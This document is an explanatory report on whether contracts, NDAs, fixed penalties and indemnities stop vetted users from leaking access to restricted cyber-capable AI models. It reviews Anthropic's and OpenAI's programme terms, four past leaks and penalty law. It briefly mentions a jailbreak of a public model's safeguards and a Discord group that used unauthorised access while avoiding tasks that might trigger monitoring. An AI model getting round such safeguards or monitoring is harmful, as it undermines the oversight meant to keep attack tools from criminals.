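# Do NDAs and contractual penalties stop vetted users from leaking restricted AI access?

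## What do vetted AI users sign?

AI developers sometimes keep a capable model off general sale, or sell the public a version that refuses certain requests, while giving a selected group fuller use of it. They do this mainly for cyber defence. A model that can find a security flaw in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank, so developers try to get such models to defenders first. They check applicants, approve some, and have them accept a contract that forbids passing the access on. The approved organisations and people are called vetted users, and the access they receive is called restricted access. A leak occurs when someone passes that access, model files, or confidential information or findings to someone with no right to them.

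Technical controls let a developer monitor an account and shut it down, but once an engineer at an approved company has read the model's output, the developer has little except the contract to stop the engineer from sharing it. The contract's effect depends first on its wording.

### The two programmes

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in early April 2026. According to its *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model for coding, to eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations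 in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By then the original 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers from using it, and neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On that forecast, the contracts had to protect the model's exclusivity for about a year, which is a short time for a trade secret.

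OpenAI runs a more open scheme. When CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* covered the launch of Daybreak in May 2026, Trusted Access for Cyber was the name of one level of access within it. By November OpenAI was calling the whole Trusted Access for Cyber programme "Daybreak Access", though the contract still uses the older name. The first of its two tiers, Daybreak Blue, makes several of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse security work. The second, Daybreak Red, adds models specialised for cyber tasks, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, and suits work like penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

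In August 2026 OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major security vendors (CyberScoop, *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*). The following month it committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support, to be used over six months, according to Mboizi's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (2026). This wider access puts more people in a position to leak.

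### What can leak, and what a contract can do about it

Four different things can escape from a programme like this, and a remedy that works for one may be useless for another.

Access itself leaks when someone shares a password or an API key (a code that lets a program use an account), or runs a service that secretly sends outsiders' requests through an approved account. The April 2026 Mythos incident, covered in the next section, concerned access. The developer can stop this kind of leak once it notices.

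Neither programme normally gives vetted users the model files, which are the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy could run the model without the developer, even after losing their account. Glasswing partners reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's interface or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms, and Daybreak users work through OpenAI's products, its API or Amazon's cloud. A customer could still try to imitate a model by collecting its answers in bulk. Both companies forbid reverse engineering, and OpenAI's definition explicitly includes "model extraction".

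Findings are what users discover with the model, especially unpatched vulnerabilities. Nobody can take back a leaked finding, but it becomes less useful to attackers as users install the patch. The last category is facts about the programme, such as who takes part or what an unreleased model can do. Leaking these may embarrass the developer or help a competitor without giving anyone a means of attack.

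Developers have five contractual tools to choose from:

- A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, or a clause in one, that forbids passing on specified information.
- Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties fix in advance as payable on breach, which spares the injured side from proving its loss. Under the penalty rule, explained in the section on court orders, courts refuse or reduce a sum out of proportion to the interest it protects.
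- An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses or claims that fall on the other party. If criminals used a vetted user's account to break into a hospital and the hospital sued the developer, an indemnity could shift that bill to the vetted user.
- An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.
- Revocation is the developer's withdrawal of access, and it needs no court.

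### OpenAI's Participant Addendum

An organisation that wants Daybreak submits an intake form and, by doing so, accepts OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum. The addendum has six main clauses, described here as worded in August 2026. By late November, OpenAI had renamed the form *Request Daybreak Access* and may also have revised the clauses. The company's general *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, contain nothing specific to Daybreak.

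The addendum attaches to OpenAI's standard Services Agreement, or to the customer's own Enterprise Agreement with OpenAI if it has signed one. Customers who come through Amazon's Bedrock platform have another version.

In clause 1, the customer warrants that its answers on the form are true and agrees to report changes. A false answer or an unreported change counts as a material breach. So if OpenAI suspects a leak but cannot prove it, it may still be able to show a material breach by proving that the applicant misdescribed itself. Clauses 2 and 3 limit use to the customer's own personnel and to authorised defensive work. They ban what OpenAI terms "Cyber Abuse", which ranges from credential theft to helping sanctioned groups. Customers may still disclose vulnerabilities responsibly, as long as this gives attackers no actionable help.

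Clause 4 is the most relevant to leaks. It covers "Approved Access Credentials", meaning the organisation's ID, its API keys and the individual user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer is responsible for all activity on them, with no exception for stolen keys or rogue employees, so OpenAI does not have to work out who at the customer did what. The customer may not share the credentials with third parties, or share or sell access to the capabilities behind them, without OpenAI's prior written consent. The ban on sharing capabilities applies even to a firm that keeps its keys to itself but lets outsiders send requests through its software.

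The same clause requires the customer to notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use, including use by its own staff for an unapproved purpose. Reporting gives OpenAI a reason to suspend the account and perhaps evidence for a claim, but failing to report is a further breach. A self-interested customer would consider how likely OpenAI is to find out anyway, so the duty probably works best when OpenAI's own monitoring is good.

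Clause 5 of the addendum lets OpenAI take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business. It may suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents, attach new conditions, or take legal action. Under the May 2025 version of the ordinary Services Agreement, OpenAI could suspend a customer for a violation, a legal requirement or a security emergency, but it promised reasonable efforts to give notice and, in an emergency, to limit the suspension. The addendum has no such qualifications. OpenAI can act under clause 5 on suspicion alone, and can do so faster and with less proof than under any other power in the document.

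Clause 6, the indemnity, requires the customer to cover liabilities, damages and costs, including reasonable lawyers' fees, that are payable to a third party because someone used the approved credentials in violation of the addendum. It would cover the hospital's claim in the example above, but not OpenAI's own losses, such as the cost of an investigation or the commercial harm from a competitor seeing a model early. OpenAI would have to bring an ordinary claim for breach and prove its losses to recover those.

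The clause ends by removing the Services Agreement's limits on the customer's liability. Under the general agreement, neither side owes more than the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, and unpaid bills. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows the same exceptions in the version dated 1 January 2026. Since indemnities and deliberate wrongdoing were already outside the cap, the addendum adds only unlimited liability for OpenAI's own losses from a merely careless breach, such as leaving an API key in a public code repository.

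It is less clear whether the removal of the limits covers leaks of information. The limits are removed for "this TAC Addendum", which has no confidentiality clause of its own. An employee who carelessly forwards a confidential OpenAI briefing breaks the Services Agreement's confidentiality section but arguably nothing in the addendum, so the customer could argue that the twelve-month cap still applies. OpenAI would answer that the addendum forms part of the Services Agreement, and the wording allows both readings.

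Only government bodies that the law prohibits from agreeing to the indemnity are exempt from it. A private contractor working for a ministry is not. OpenAI's standard agreement for US federal buyers, which the General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026, has no customer indemnity. It lets OpenAI suspend access only where the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and disputes follow the federal procedure for government contracts. It keeps the duty of confidentiality and the liability cap. The addendum also has three extra terms for the programme's government tier, which tie use to an approved government mission and add no financial consequences.

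The addendum contains no liquidated damages clause, so even a customer that clearly broke the rule against sharing keys owes no preset sum for doing so. The closest provision in the general agreement covers purchases. If the contract ends for almost any reason other than OpenAI's own breach, the customer must immediately pay the rest of its minimum spending commitment. That could hurt a customer with a large commitment, but the amount is based on what the customer agreed to buy, not on the harm from a leak.

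### Anthropic's published terms

Anthropic has published much less than OpenAI. Section G of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* is a short paragraph on trusted access and verification programmes. Anthropic may offer certain models or capabilities only to participants. It shows them any additional programme terms before access, and they must accept those terms to take part. Anthropic may suspend, change or end a programme, or one customer's participation, with whatever notice the programme terms provide. Any equivalent of OpenAI's terms on credentials, reporting and liability would be in those additional terms or in the general contract.

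A neighbouring provision lets Anthropic retain and review customers' inputs and outputs for safety on models it designates as "Covered Models", even where it had otherwise agreed to store nothing. A developer with those records has a far better chance of noticing a shared account and later proving that it was shared.

Anthropic's general contract, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, sets the customer's other duties, which resemble those in OpenAI's terms. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, must promptly report a compromise, and may not resell the service without approval. It must also defend Anthropic against third-party claims over use that violates the usage policy, the service-specific terms or the ban on resale, and pay any resulting judgments.

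The difference is in the liability cap. Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, with an exception only for indemnities. These limits cover breaches of confidentiality, including, as written, deliberate ones, although the cap applies only as far as the law permits.

This cap can be low. Glasswing's list price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. A partner that put in a billion tokens of code and got back 200 million would owe $50,000. If it spent nothing else that year, Anthropic could recover at most $50,000 under the general terms for a leaked confidential document. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, so some partners may have paid very little. Glasswing's own terms may well replace this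 cap, since Anthropic's lawyers presumably considered it.

### What the confidentiality clauses cover

Both companies include similar NDAs in their general terms. Each NDA covers information that a party marks as confidential or that the recipient should reasonably recognise as confidential. The recipient may share it only with employees, agents and similar people who need it and are under equally strict duties, and is responsible for their breaches. The NDAs would probably cover an unreleased model's test results, but they do not cover information that has become public through no fault of the recipient.

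The confidentiality clause does not stop customers from publishing their findings. Under both contracts the customer owns the model's outputs, and Anthropic explicitly classes them as the customer's confidential information, so the clause obliges the developer to keep them secret. A bank that announced an unpatched flaw which Mythos Preview had found in widely used software would not, on these general terms, have breached its duty of confidentiality to Anthropic. OpenAI can restrict publication indirectly, through its Cyber Abuse rules, if the publication amounts to actionable help for attackers. Otherwise any duty to keep quiet until a patch is ready has to come from programme terms or from a separate agreement with the software's maker.

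OpenAI and Anthropic treat facts about the programme differently. OpenAI's May 2025 text bars either side from making public statements about the relationship or the agreement without written permission. Anthropic's publicity clause mainly lets Anthropic name the customer unless the customer opts out.

The duty of confidentiality may also not outlast the contract. Anthropic lists confidentiality among the sections that continue after the contract ends. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement leaves it off the equivalent list, while the version for federal buyers includes it. OpenAI could still argue that a duty that arose during the contract continues, but a former customer could cite the omission in response.

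Both companies can seek injunctions in court, even though their disputes otherwise go to private arbitration. Anthropic's arbitration section does not stop either side from seeking equitable relief, which includes injunctions. OpenAI's exception covers orders to stop unauthorised use or abuse of its services, and intellectual property infringement. That exception plainly fits a shared account but fits a leaked briefing less well, although in the confidentiality section the customer acknowledges that money alone would not be a sufficient remedy for disclosure.

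### Who has signed, and which agreements are private

The addendum binds the customer organisation, which OpenAI defines as the entity named in the form. The person who submits the form attests that they have authority to sign for that entity. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside verification firm then checks the business, and the customer's own administrators decide which staff get access. OpenAI may verify an enterprise this way without checking each person's identity. An engineer who is given access six months later does not sign the addendum. The engineer owes any duty of confidentiality under these contracts to the employer, which must answer to the developer.

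Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue on their own behalf deal directly with OpenAI. They prove their identity, protect their account with a physical security key and must agree to the Cyber Abuse Policy. The addendum that adds an indemnity and removes the caps was written for organisations, not individuals.

Several of the most important agreements are private. Anthropic has not published the terms of its Glasswing programme, whose confidentiality provisions it changed after launch, as the section on disclosures that a contract cannot forbid explains. OpenAI's individually negotiated Enterprise Agreements are also private, as are the contracts of Daybreak's commercial partners. The partner contracts must differ from the standard form. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare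 among the firms that would use the models to protect their own customers, which OpenAI does not allow ordinary Daybreak users to do. The absence of liquidated damages is therefore certain only for the published documents, since any of the private agreements could set a fixed sum for a breach.

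## Who was penalised when restricted AI models leaked?

No developer is publicly known to have collected money from anyone after a restricted model leaked. Four leaks drew wide attention between 2023 and 2026: Meta's LLaMA, a Mistral model nicknamed Miqu, OpenAI's Sora, and Claude Mythos Preview. As far as is publicly known, none led to a lawsuit against the leaker, and the only sanction came in the Sora case, when OpenAI switched off access for all its early testers, including those who had nothing to do with the leak.

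The first three cases are imperfect guides to Glasswing or Daybreak because they involved general language models and a video tool, whose developers had less to fear from misuse by outsiders.

### LLaMA, February 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It considered applications case by case from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Approved applicants accepted a licence that limited them to non-commercial research, then downloaded the model files and ran them on their own machines. Meta could not then see what they did with the files or switch off the models, so it depended on the licence and its choice of applicants.

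About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the files. A torrent lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops.

Meta never publicly named the leaker. It could have been anyone Meta had approved by then, or possibly someone who had lied on the form, since Meta said that some people had tried to get round the approval process. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites such as GitHub and went on approving researchers. The public pressure fell on Meta. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg demanding an explanation of the leak.

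In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Even if Meta had found the leaker by then, it would have struggled to convince a court that the spread of LLaMA had caused it much financial loss, because it had just given away a better model.

### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. It also reported that users began to suspect the model belonged to the French developer Mistral, partly because the listing gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models.

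Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had quantised the leaked copy, compressing it by storing its numbers less precisely, and the copy carried a watermark. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, a developer can tell which customer's copy leaked. Mistral had evidently identified the customer, though Mensch did not say whether it used the watermark to do so. Meta never publicly identified the source of its own leak.

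So Mistral knew which organisation to hold responsible, and apparently what kind of person had leaked the model. Mensch responded publicly by joking on the Hugging Face listing that the poster "might consider attribution", and he left the files up. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that the company planned to have them removed.

The model's age probably explains much of this. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2, which was already free to download, and finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. When the model leaked about four months later, Mensch was already hinting at something better. The customer could have had the finished files for no longer than those four months, but Mistral has not said when it delivered them or what the customer had signed.

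Mistral may still have punished someone in private. It could have ended the customer's early access or negotiated a payment, and the customer could have dismissed the employee. Companies usually agree to keep such settlements quiet, so the silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. But a secret penalty deters only the people penalised. Mistral's other early-access customers saw an employee leak a model and the chief executive make light of it.

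### Sora, November 2024

In February 2024, OpenAI previewed Sora, which generates video from a written description. It invited a few hundred artists and filmmakers to try it before release. On 26 November, some of them opened it to everyone by putting up a Hugging Face page that passed visitors' requests through the testers' own access. In an open letter published beside it, they accused OpenAI of using artists as unpaid testers and as publicity, and complained that they needed the company's approval to share their clips.

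OpenAI cut the page off after about three hours by pausing Sora for every tester while it investigated. A spokesperson said that the programme was voluntary and that the artists' only obligations were to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details private during development. Opening the tool to the public would be hard to reconcile with either obligation.

Suspects were easier to identify here than in the other cases. Artists signed the letter under their own names, although a signature does not prove that someone built the page. OpenAI presumably also had records of whose access the page had used. OpenAI announced no claim against any of the artists. It released Sora to paying customers on 9 December, 13 days after the leak, so a court assessing damages would have had only about two weeks of lost secrecy to consider. Suing artists who were complaining about unpaid work would also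 have strengthened their complaint.

The pause punished the protesters and the artists who had kept to the terms equally, and neither group lost much because the public release was so close. People who want to be seen breaking the rules are also hard to deter by taking away a tool they are denouncing.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model through the environment of one of Anthropic's outside contractors, apparently with help from someone who worked there. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April, when the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks. Its members shared screenshots and gave a live demonstration to prove they had access, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized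 users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

The group could use the model but did not get its files. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

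The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, and nobody has reported that it was a Glasswing partner. The contracts in the previous section bind customers, so a promise from Apple or JPMorganChase, however strict, does not restrain the contractor's employee. An Anthropic spokesperson later said that there had never been a specific Glasswing NDA but that the partners' agreements contained confidentiality protections, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The terms that the employee and the contractor had agreed to are not public.

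Contracts did not prevent an earlier Mythos leak either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the model's existence first became known because Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. This leak came from somewhere else, but the arithmetic supports his reasoning. If 5,000 people have access and each has an independent 1-in-5,000 chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000, or about 63%. Even a very effective deterrent that halved each person's chance would reduce the programme's risk only to about 39%.

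Anthropic also seems to have been slow to notice. The group avoided cybersecurity tasks partly because these might have alerted the company, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, a copy of an article from The Verge. In the same article, security researcher Lukasz Olejnik pointed out that Anthropic can log and track how people use its models. If the group had not talked to a journalist, the access might have continued for much longer, and there may be other groups that did not talk. Lindner said that China must already have the model, but he offered no direct evidence, only the reasoning that a state could do what a Discord group had done.

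Bloomberg's source asked for anonymity "for fear of reprisal", so they evidently thought some punishment was possible, but they spoke anyway. It is unclear whether the source belonged to the group or what reprisal they feared, so this is only a hint about how people respond to threats.

When Jungco covered the incident on 22 April in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, the contractor had not been publicly named and Anthropic's investigation was still open. By early December 2026, Anthropic had apparently published no findings, and no dismissal, lawsuit or criminal charge had become public. Anthropic may well have dropped the contractor, and the contractor may have dismissed the employee, without announcing it. The members of the Discord group had probably signed no agreement with Anthropic that covered Mythos, so a claim against them would need a basis other than an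 NDA.

### SK Telecom, which lost access without a known leak

No later leak from Glasswing or Daybreak seems to have become public by early December 2026. The closest case was in June, when a vetted user lost its access, although nobody has shown that it leaked anything.

Anthropic gave the Trump administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. Officials believed one of the 50, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises this account, which anonymous officials gave to the Washington Post. WIRED then identified the company as SK Telecom. The White House told Anthropic to end SK Telecom's access and Anthropic did so at once, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*.

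SK Telecom denied having ties to China. Its parent group does a lot of business there and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. South Korea's three big operators all denied involvement in the dispute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* noted that the revocation came days before a much larger one. On Friday 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its newest Mythos model and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, to US citizens. The order would have shut out even Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company withdrew both models from everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos two weeks later, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

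Accounts of the motive for the order differ. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one anonymous source who said the order stemmed partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave a different reason, that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Gizmodo took the Post's account to mean that the supposed intruder was a company Anthropic had approved, which would mean there was no leak.

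The largest recorded loss of access therefore came from a government order, which cut off every vetted user regardless of what they had done. This does little to deter leaks, because companies have less reason to keep their promises if they can lose access even when they do.

### Files and hosted access

The table sets the four leaks side by side.

| Model | What the leaker had agreed to | What got out | How soon | Anyone identified? | Public sanction |
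|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Non-commercial research licence, if an approved researcher | Model files | About a week after the announcement | No | None; takedown notices to websites |
| Miqu (2024) | Customer's terms not public | Model files | Within about four months of training | Mistral traced the customer but named nobody | None |
| Sora (2024) | Responsible use and confidentiality | Hosted access, for about three hours | Months into testing | Artists signed a letter | Access paused for all testers |
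| Mythos Preview (2026) | Contractor's terms not public | Hosted access, for at least two weeks | Day of the announcement | A contractor's employee, unnamed | None known |

These cases became public because hobbyists and protesters tend to publicise their leaks. Someone who sold access to a competitor or an intelligence service would try to keep it secret, and so would the buyer. The public record therefore probably underrepresents people who leaked for money compared with those who leaked out of curiosity or grievance. Financial penalties might be expected to influence paid leakers most.

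It also leaves out everyone who considered leaking and decided against it. Most of the Sora testers had the tool for some time and never opened it to the public. Perhaps the confidentiality terms deterred some of them, or perhaps they liked having early access and didn't want to share it. Finding out would require a comparison with similar people who had signed nothing, and no developer has published one. The absence of a known leak from the 200 or so organisations in Glasswing is just as hard to attribute to confidentiality terms, because good monitoring or careful selection would have the same result.

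In these cases, a developer's options after a leak depended mostly on whether files got out. Meta's takedown notices made LLaMA a little harder to find, but every existing copy kept working. A contract can only deter a leak of files beforehand or bring compensation afterwards, and there is no public sign that Meta or Mistral received any this way.

With hosted access, stopping a leak depended on how soon the developer noticed it. OpenAI cut off access to Sora within three hours because the artists had announced what they were doing. The Mythos group kept quiet, so Anthropic's ability to cut it off was of little use for two weeks. Cutting off access also does not retrieve what people have already made, which in Sora's case was some video clips. A group that had used Mythos to look for security flaws could have kept a record of every flaw it found, though according to Bloomberg this group did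 not look for any.

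## What can a court order after a leak?

A developer's easiest claim is against a customer in its own country. Suppose an American software company has access to an American developer's restricted model, and one of the company's engineers gives an API key to a friend. The friend uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and sells the details to criminals, whose attack costs the hospital $20 million. The developer spends $400,000 investigating the leak. It wants to recover that money and get a court order to prevent further leaks.

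Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's general terms, a private arbitrator would normally decide a claim for money, applying the same contract law as a judge would.

### Proving the breach and the loss

The developer must first show that the customer probably broke the contract. This is fairly easy when the customer shared a key, because the developer's logs record which key sent each request, and OpenAI's addendum makes the customer responsible for everything done with its keys.

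Leaked information is harder to trace. If 200 organisations received the same confidential briefing and its text turns up on a forum, the developer cannot show that any one of them probably leaked it. Giving each customer a slightly different copy would help. If the leaker posted anonymously, an American developer can sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the website for the account's details. English courts can similarly order disclosure from a website that was innocently involved in someone else's wrongdoing. Neither order helps if the website has no information that identifies the leaker.

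The developer also has to prove causation, meaning that it would have avoided the loss if the customer had kept its promise. The customer might reply that the criminals would have found the flaw anyway, perhaps with another company's model. A Glasswing partner could support this argument by citing Anthropic's forecast that rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, if the harm occurred after that period.

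The loss must also be of a kind the parties could foresee when they signed. That should be less of an obstacle, since OpenAI tells applicants on the Daybreak form that malicious actors may try to exploit the same tools.

Finally, American courts require the developer to prove the amount of its loss with reasonable certainty. Invoices would prove the $400,000. Lost sales are much harder to prove for a model that was not on general sale, because there may be no sales record to compare with. A lost lead over competitors could be worth far more than the investigation, but the developer would need to show which competitor gained, what it learned and how much sooner it released something as a result. A developer that proves a breach but no loss gets nominal damages, which can be as little as a dollar.

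### When the harm falls on strangers

In the example, the leak does $20.4 million of damage, and $20 million of that falls on the hospital. Contract damages are meant to put the developer in the position it would have been in if the customer had kept its promise, so they don't cover the hospital's loss. The developer can claim only its own $400,000, about 2% of the total.

The hospital could sue the software company, but they have no contract, so it would have to show that the company owed it a legal duty to guard the key. It could also sue the developer. If it won, the $20 million would become the developer's loss, which the developer could try to recover from the software company. The value of the developer's claim therefore depends heavily on whether victims sue the developer and win, and many victims of a leaked vulnerability would never learn how the attackers got in.

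Courts occasionally award the wrongdoer's profit instead of the victim's loss. George Blake, a former British intelligence officer and Soviet spy, published a memoir in breach of his promise of secrecy. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let the government claim royalties he was owed, but called the remedy exceptional. American courts can sometimes do the same after a deliberate breach. Such an award could hurt someone who sold restricted access, but the person who put LLaMA on 4chan probably made nothing from it.

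### Fixing the sum in advance

Liquidated damages avoid these problems, because the developer has to prove only the breach. The penalty rule limits how large the sum can be.

American courts often follow section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, the agreed sum must be reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving loss. The harder the loss is to prove, the more latitude the parties have in setting the sum. An unreasonably large sum is a penalty, and the court will not enforce it. The developer can still claim whatever loss it can prove, which is $400,000 in the example.

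Under the official commentary, a substantial fixed sum is also unenforceable if the breach clearly caused no loss. Under a statute in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, a fixed sum in a contract between businesses is valid unless the customer proves that it was unreasonable when the parties signed.

The English rule comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). Makdessi had sold a large stake in a Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price and could be forced to sell his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill, the value of the firm's reputation and customer relationships. He broke it and argued that these consequences were penalties.

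Until then, English courts had generally asked whether a sum was a genuine estimate of the loss or a deterrent. The UK Supreme Court called both concepts unhelpful. It asked whether the clause was a secondary obligation, meaning one that arises only when someone breaks the contract, and whether it imposed a detriment "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Makdessi lost, and the law firm RWK Goodman (2015) explained that the buyer had a legitimate interest in his loyalty because the value of the business depended on it. The firm also complained that the court had not clearly defined "legitimate interest" or "out of all proportion".

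In the same judgment, the court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park, even though the car park's manager, ParkingEye, had no loss it could have claimed as ordinary damages. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *The law on penalties after ParkingEye v Beavis*, the court accepted that ParkingEye was managing the car park in the interests of the shops, their customers and the public, and could legitimately try to influence drivers' behaviour. That reasoning may help a developer whose main worry is harm to people outside the contract.

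Courts in many civil-law countries, where private law is based on a code, can reduce an excessive penalty and enforce the rest. A French judge may do this even if the customer does not ask, and the contract cannot exclude this power. German courts have a similar power, but a business that promised the penalty in the course of trade normally cannot ask them to use it. The business can still challenge a clause in the other side's standard terms as unfair, and if it succeeds, the whole clause is void.

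### A clause fixing $5 million for each leak

Suppose the contract in the example had a clause requiring the customer to pay the developer $5 million for each leak. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a clause, and no court is known to have ruled on one in a contract for restricted access to an AI model.

In the United States, the developer would want to show how it reached its $5 million figure. For example, it might have estimated before signing that nine leaks in ten would cost $200,000 each to investigate, while the tenth would force it to withdraw the model for months and lose $45 million in revenue. The average is 0.9 × $0.2 million + 0.1 × $45 million, or about $4.7 million. The $5 million figure looks reasonable against that forecast, and the difficulty of proving lost revenue would also help the developer's case.

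The customer could challenge the estimates, because few leaks are on record and no developer has published what one cost. The customer would also point out that the developer charges the same $5 million for a key that someone used for ten minutes as for a stolen copy of the model. American courts have often treated a single sum for both trivial and serious breaches as a sign of a penalty.

The hospital's $20 million belongs in the developer's forecast only to the extent that the developer expected to have to pay such victims. A developer that chose $5 million because of what criminals might do to hospitals, or just to frighten its customers, has not estimated its own loss.

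The outcome of the leak may also matter. If monitoring blocked the key before the friend could use it, and the developer lost nothing, section 356 would probably defeat the $5 million claim. The developer would have a better chance under the Californian statute, because the test is whether the amount was reasonable when the contract was signed.

In England, the penalty rule applies because the $5 million is due only on a breach. The developer clearly has a legitimate interest in keeping a tool that finds unknown software flaws away from attackers, and after ParkingEye it can argue that this interest includes protecting the public. The court would then decide whether $5 million was out of all proportion to that interest.

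The customer's bargaining power and access to legal advice would matter. Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) quotes the majority's view that, in a negotiated contract between properly advised parties of comparable bargaining power, there is a "strong initial presumption" that the parties are the best judges of what is legitimate. A large bank that had negotiated the clause through its lawyers would struggle to overcome that presumption. A 20-person security firm that had accepted a standard form would have more room to argue that the sum was disproportionate, although the firm's small size alone would not make it so.

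An English court would therefore be more likely than an American one to enforce the clause against a large customer. A court in either country could still reject it if the contract defines a leak too broadly. If telling a spouse that the company uses Mythos Preview counts as a leak, $5 million is hard to defend. It would be safer to match the amount to the seriousness of the leak, with perhaps $50,000 for a shared key that the customer reports within a day and $5 million for deliberately passing an unpatched vulnerability to an outsider. The contract should also explain how to count leaks. If 40 people use the same leaked key, the developer might count 40 leaks and claim $200 million, and a clause that allows that looks much more like a penalty.

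A developer might try to avoid the penalty rule by offering usage credits that the customer keeps only if nothing leaks. The English court treated Makdessi's lost instalments as an adjustment to the price, so this might work in England, but it is riskier in California. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), a lender charged extra interest for early repayment but waived it for borrowers who had always paid on time. The California Supreme Court held that, despite the wording, the charge was a penalty for late payment.

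A valid fixed sum can also limit what the developer recovers, because it normally replaces ordinary damages for the same breach. If the leak cost the developer $45 million in revenue, the developer would still get only the agreed $5 million.

### Indemnities and uncapped liability

OpenAI's indemnity sets no fixed sum and would cover a claim by the hospital against OpenAI. The penalty rule is unlikely to be a problem, because the payment would match what OpenAI actually owes the hospital.

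That also means the indemnity pays out little unless a victim brings a claim. If the hospital never sues OpenAI, the customer owes nothing under the indemnity for the hospital's loss. If the hospital sues and fails because OpenAI owed it no legal duty, the customer pays OpenAI's defence costs, but the hospital still bears its own $20 million loss.

The indemnity may not cover leaked findings, because it depends on misuse of the approved credentials. Suppose an engineer uses the model for authorised work, finds a flaw, and a month later emails the details to a criminal. The customer could argue that nobody misused the credentials and that the wrongful act was sending the email. OpenAI would answer that the claim still arose from access under the addendum, but the wording gives the customer a reasonable case.

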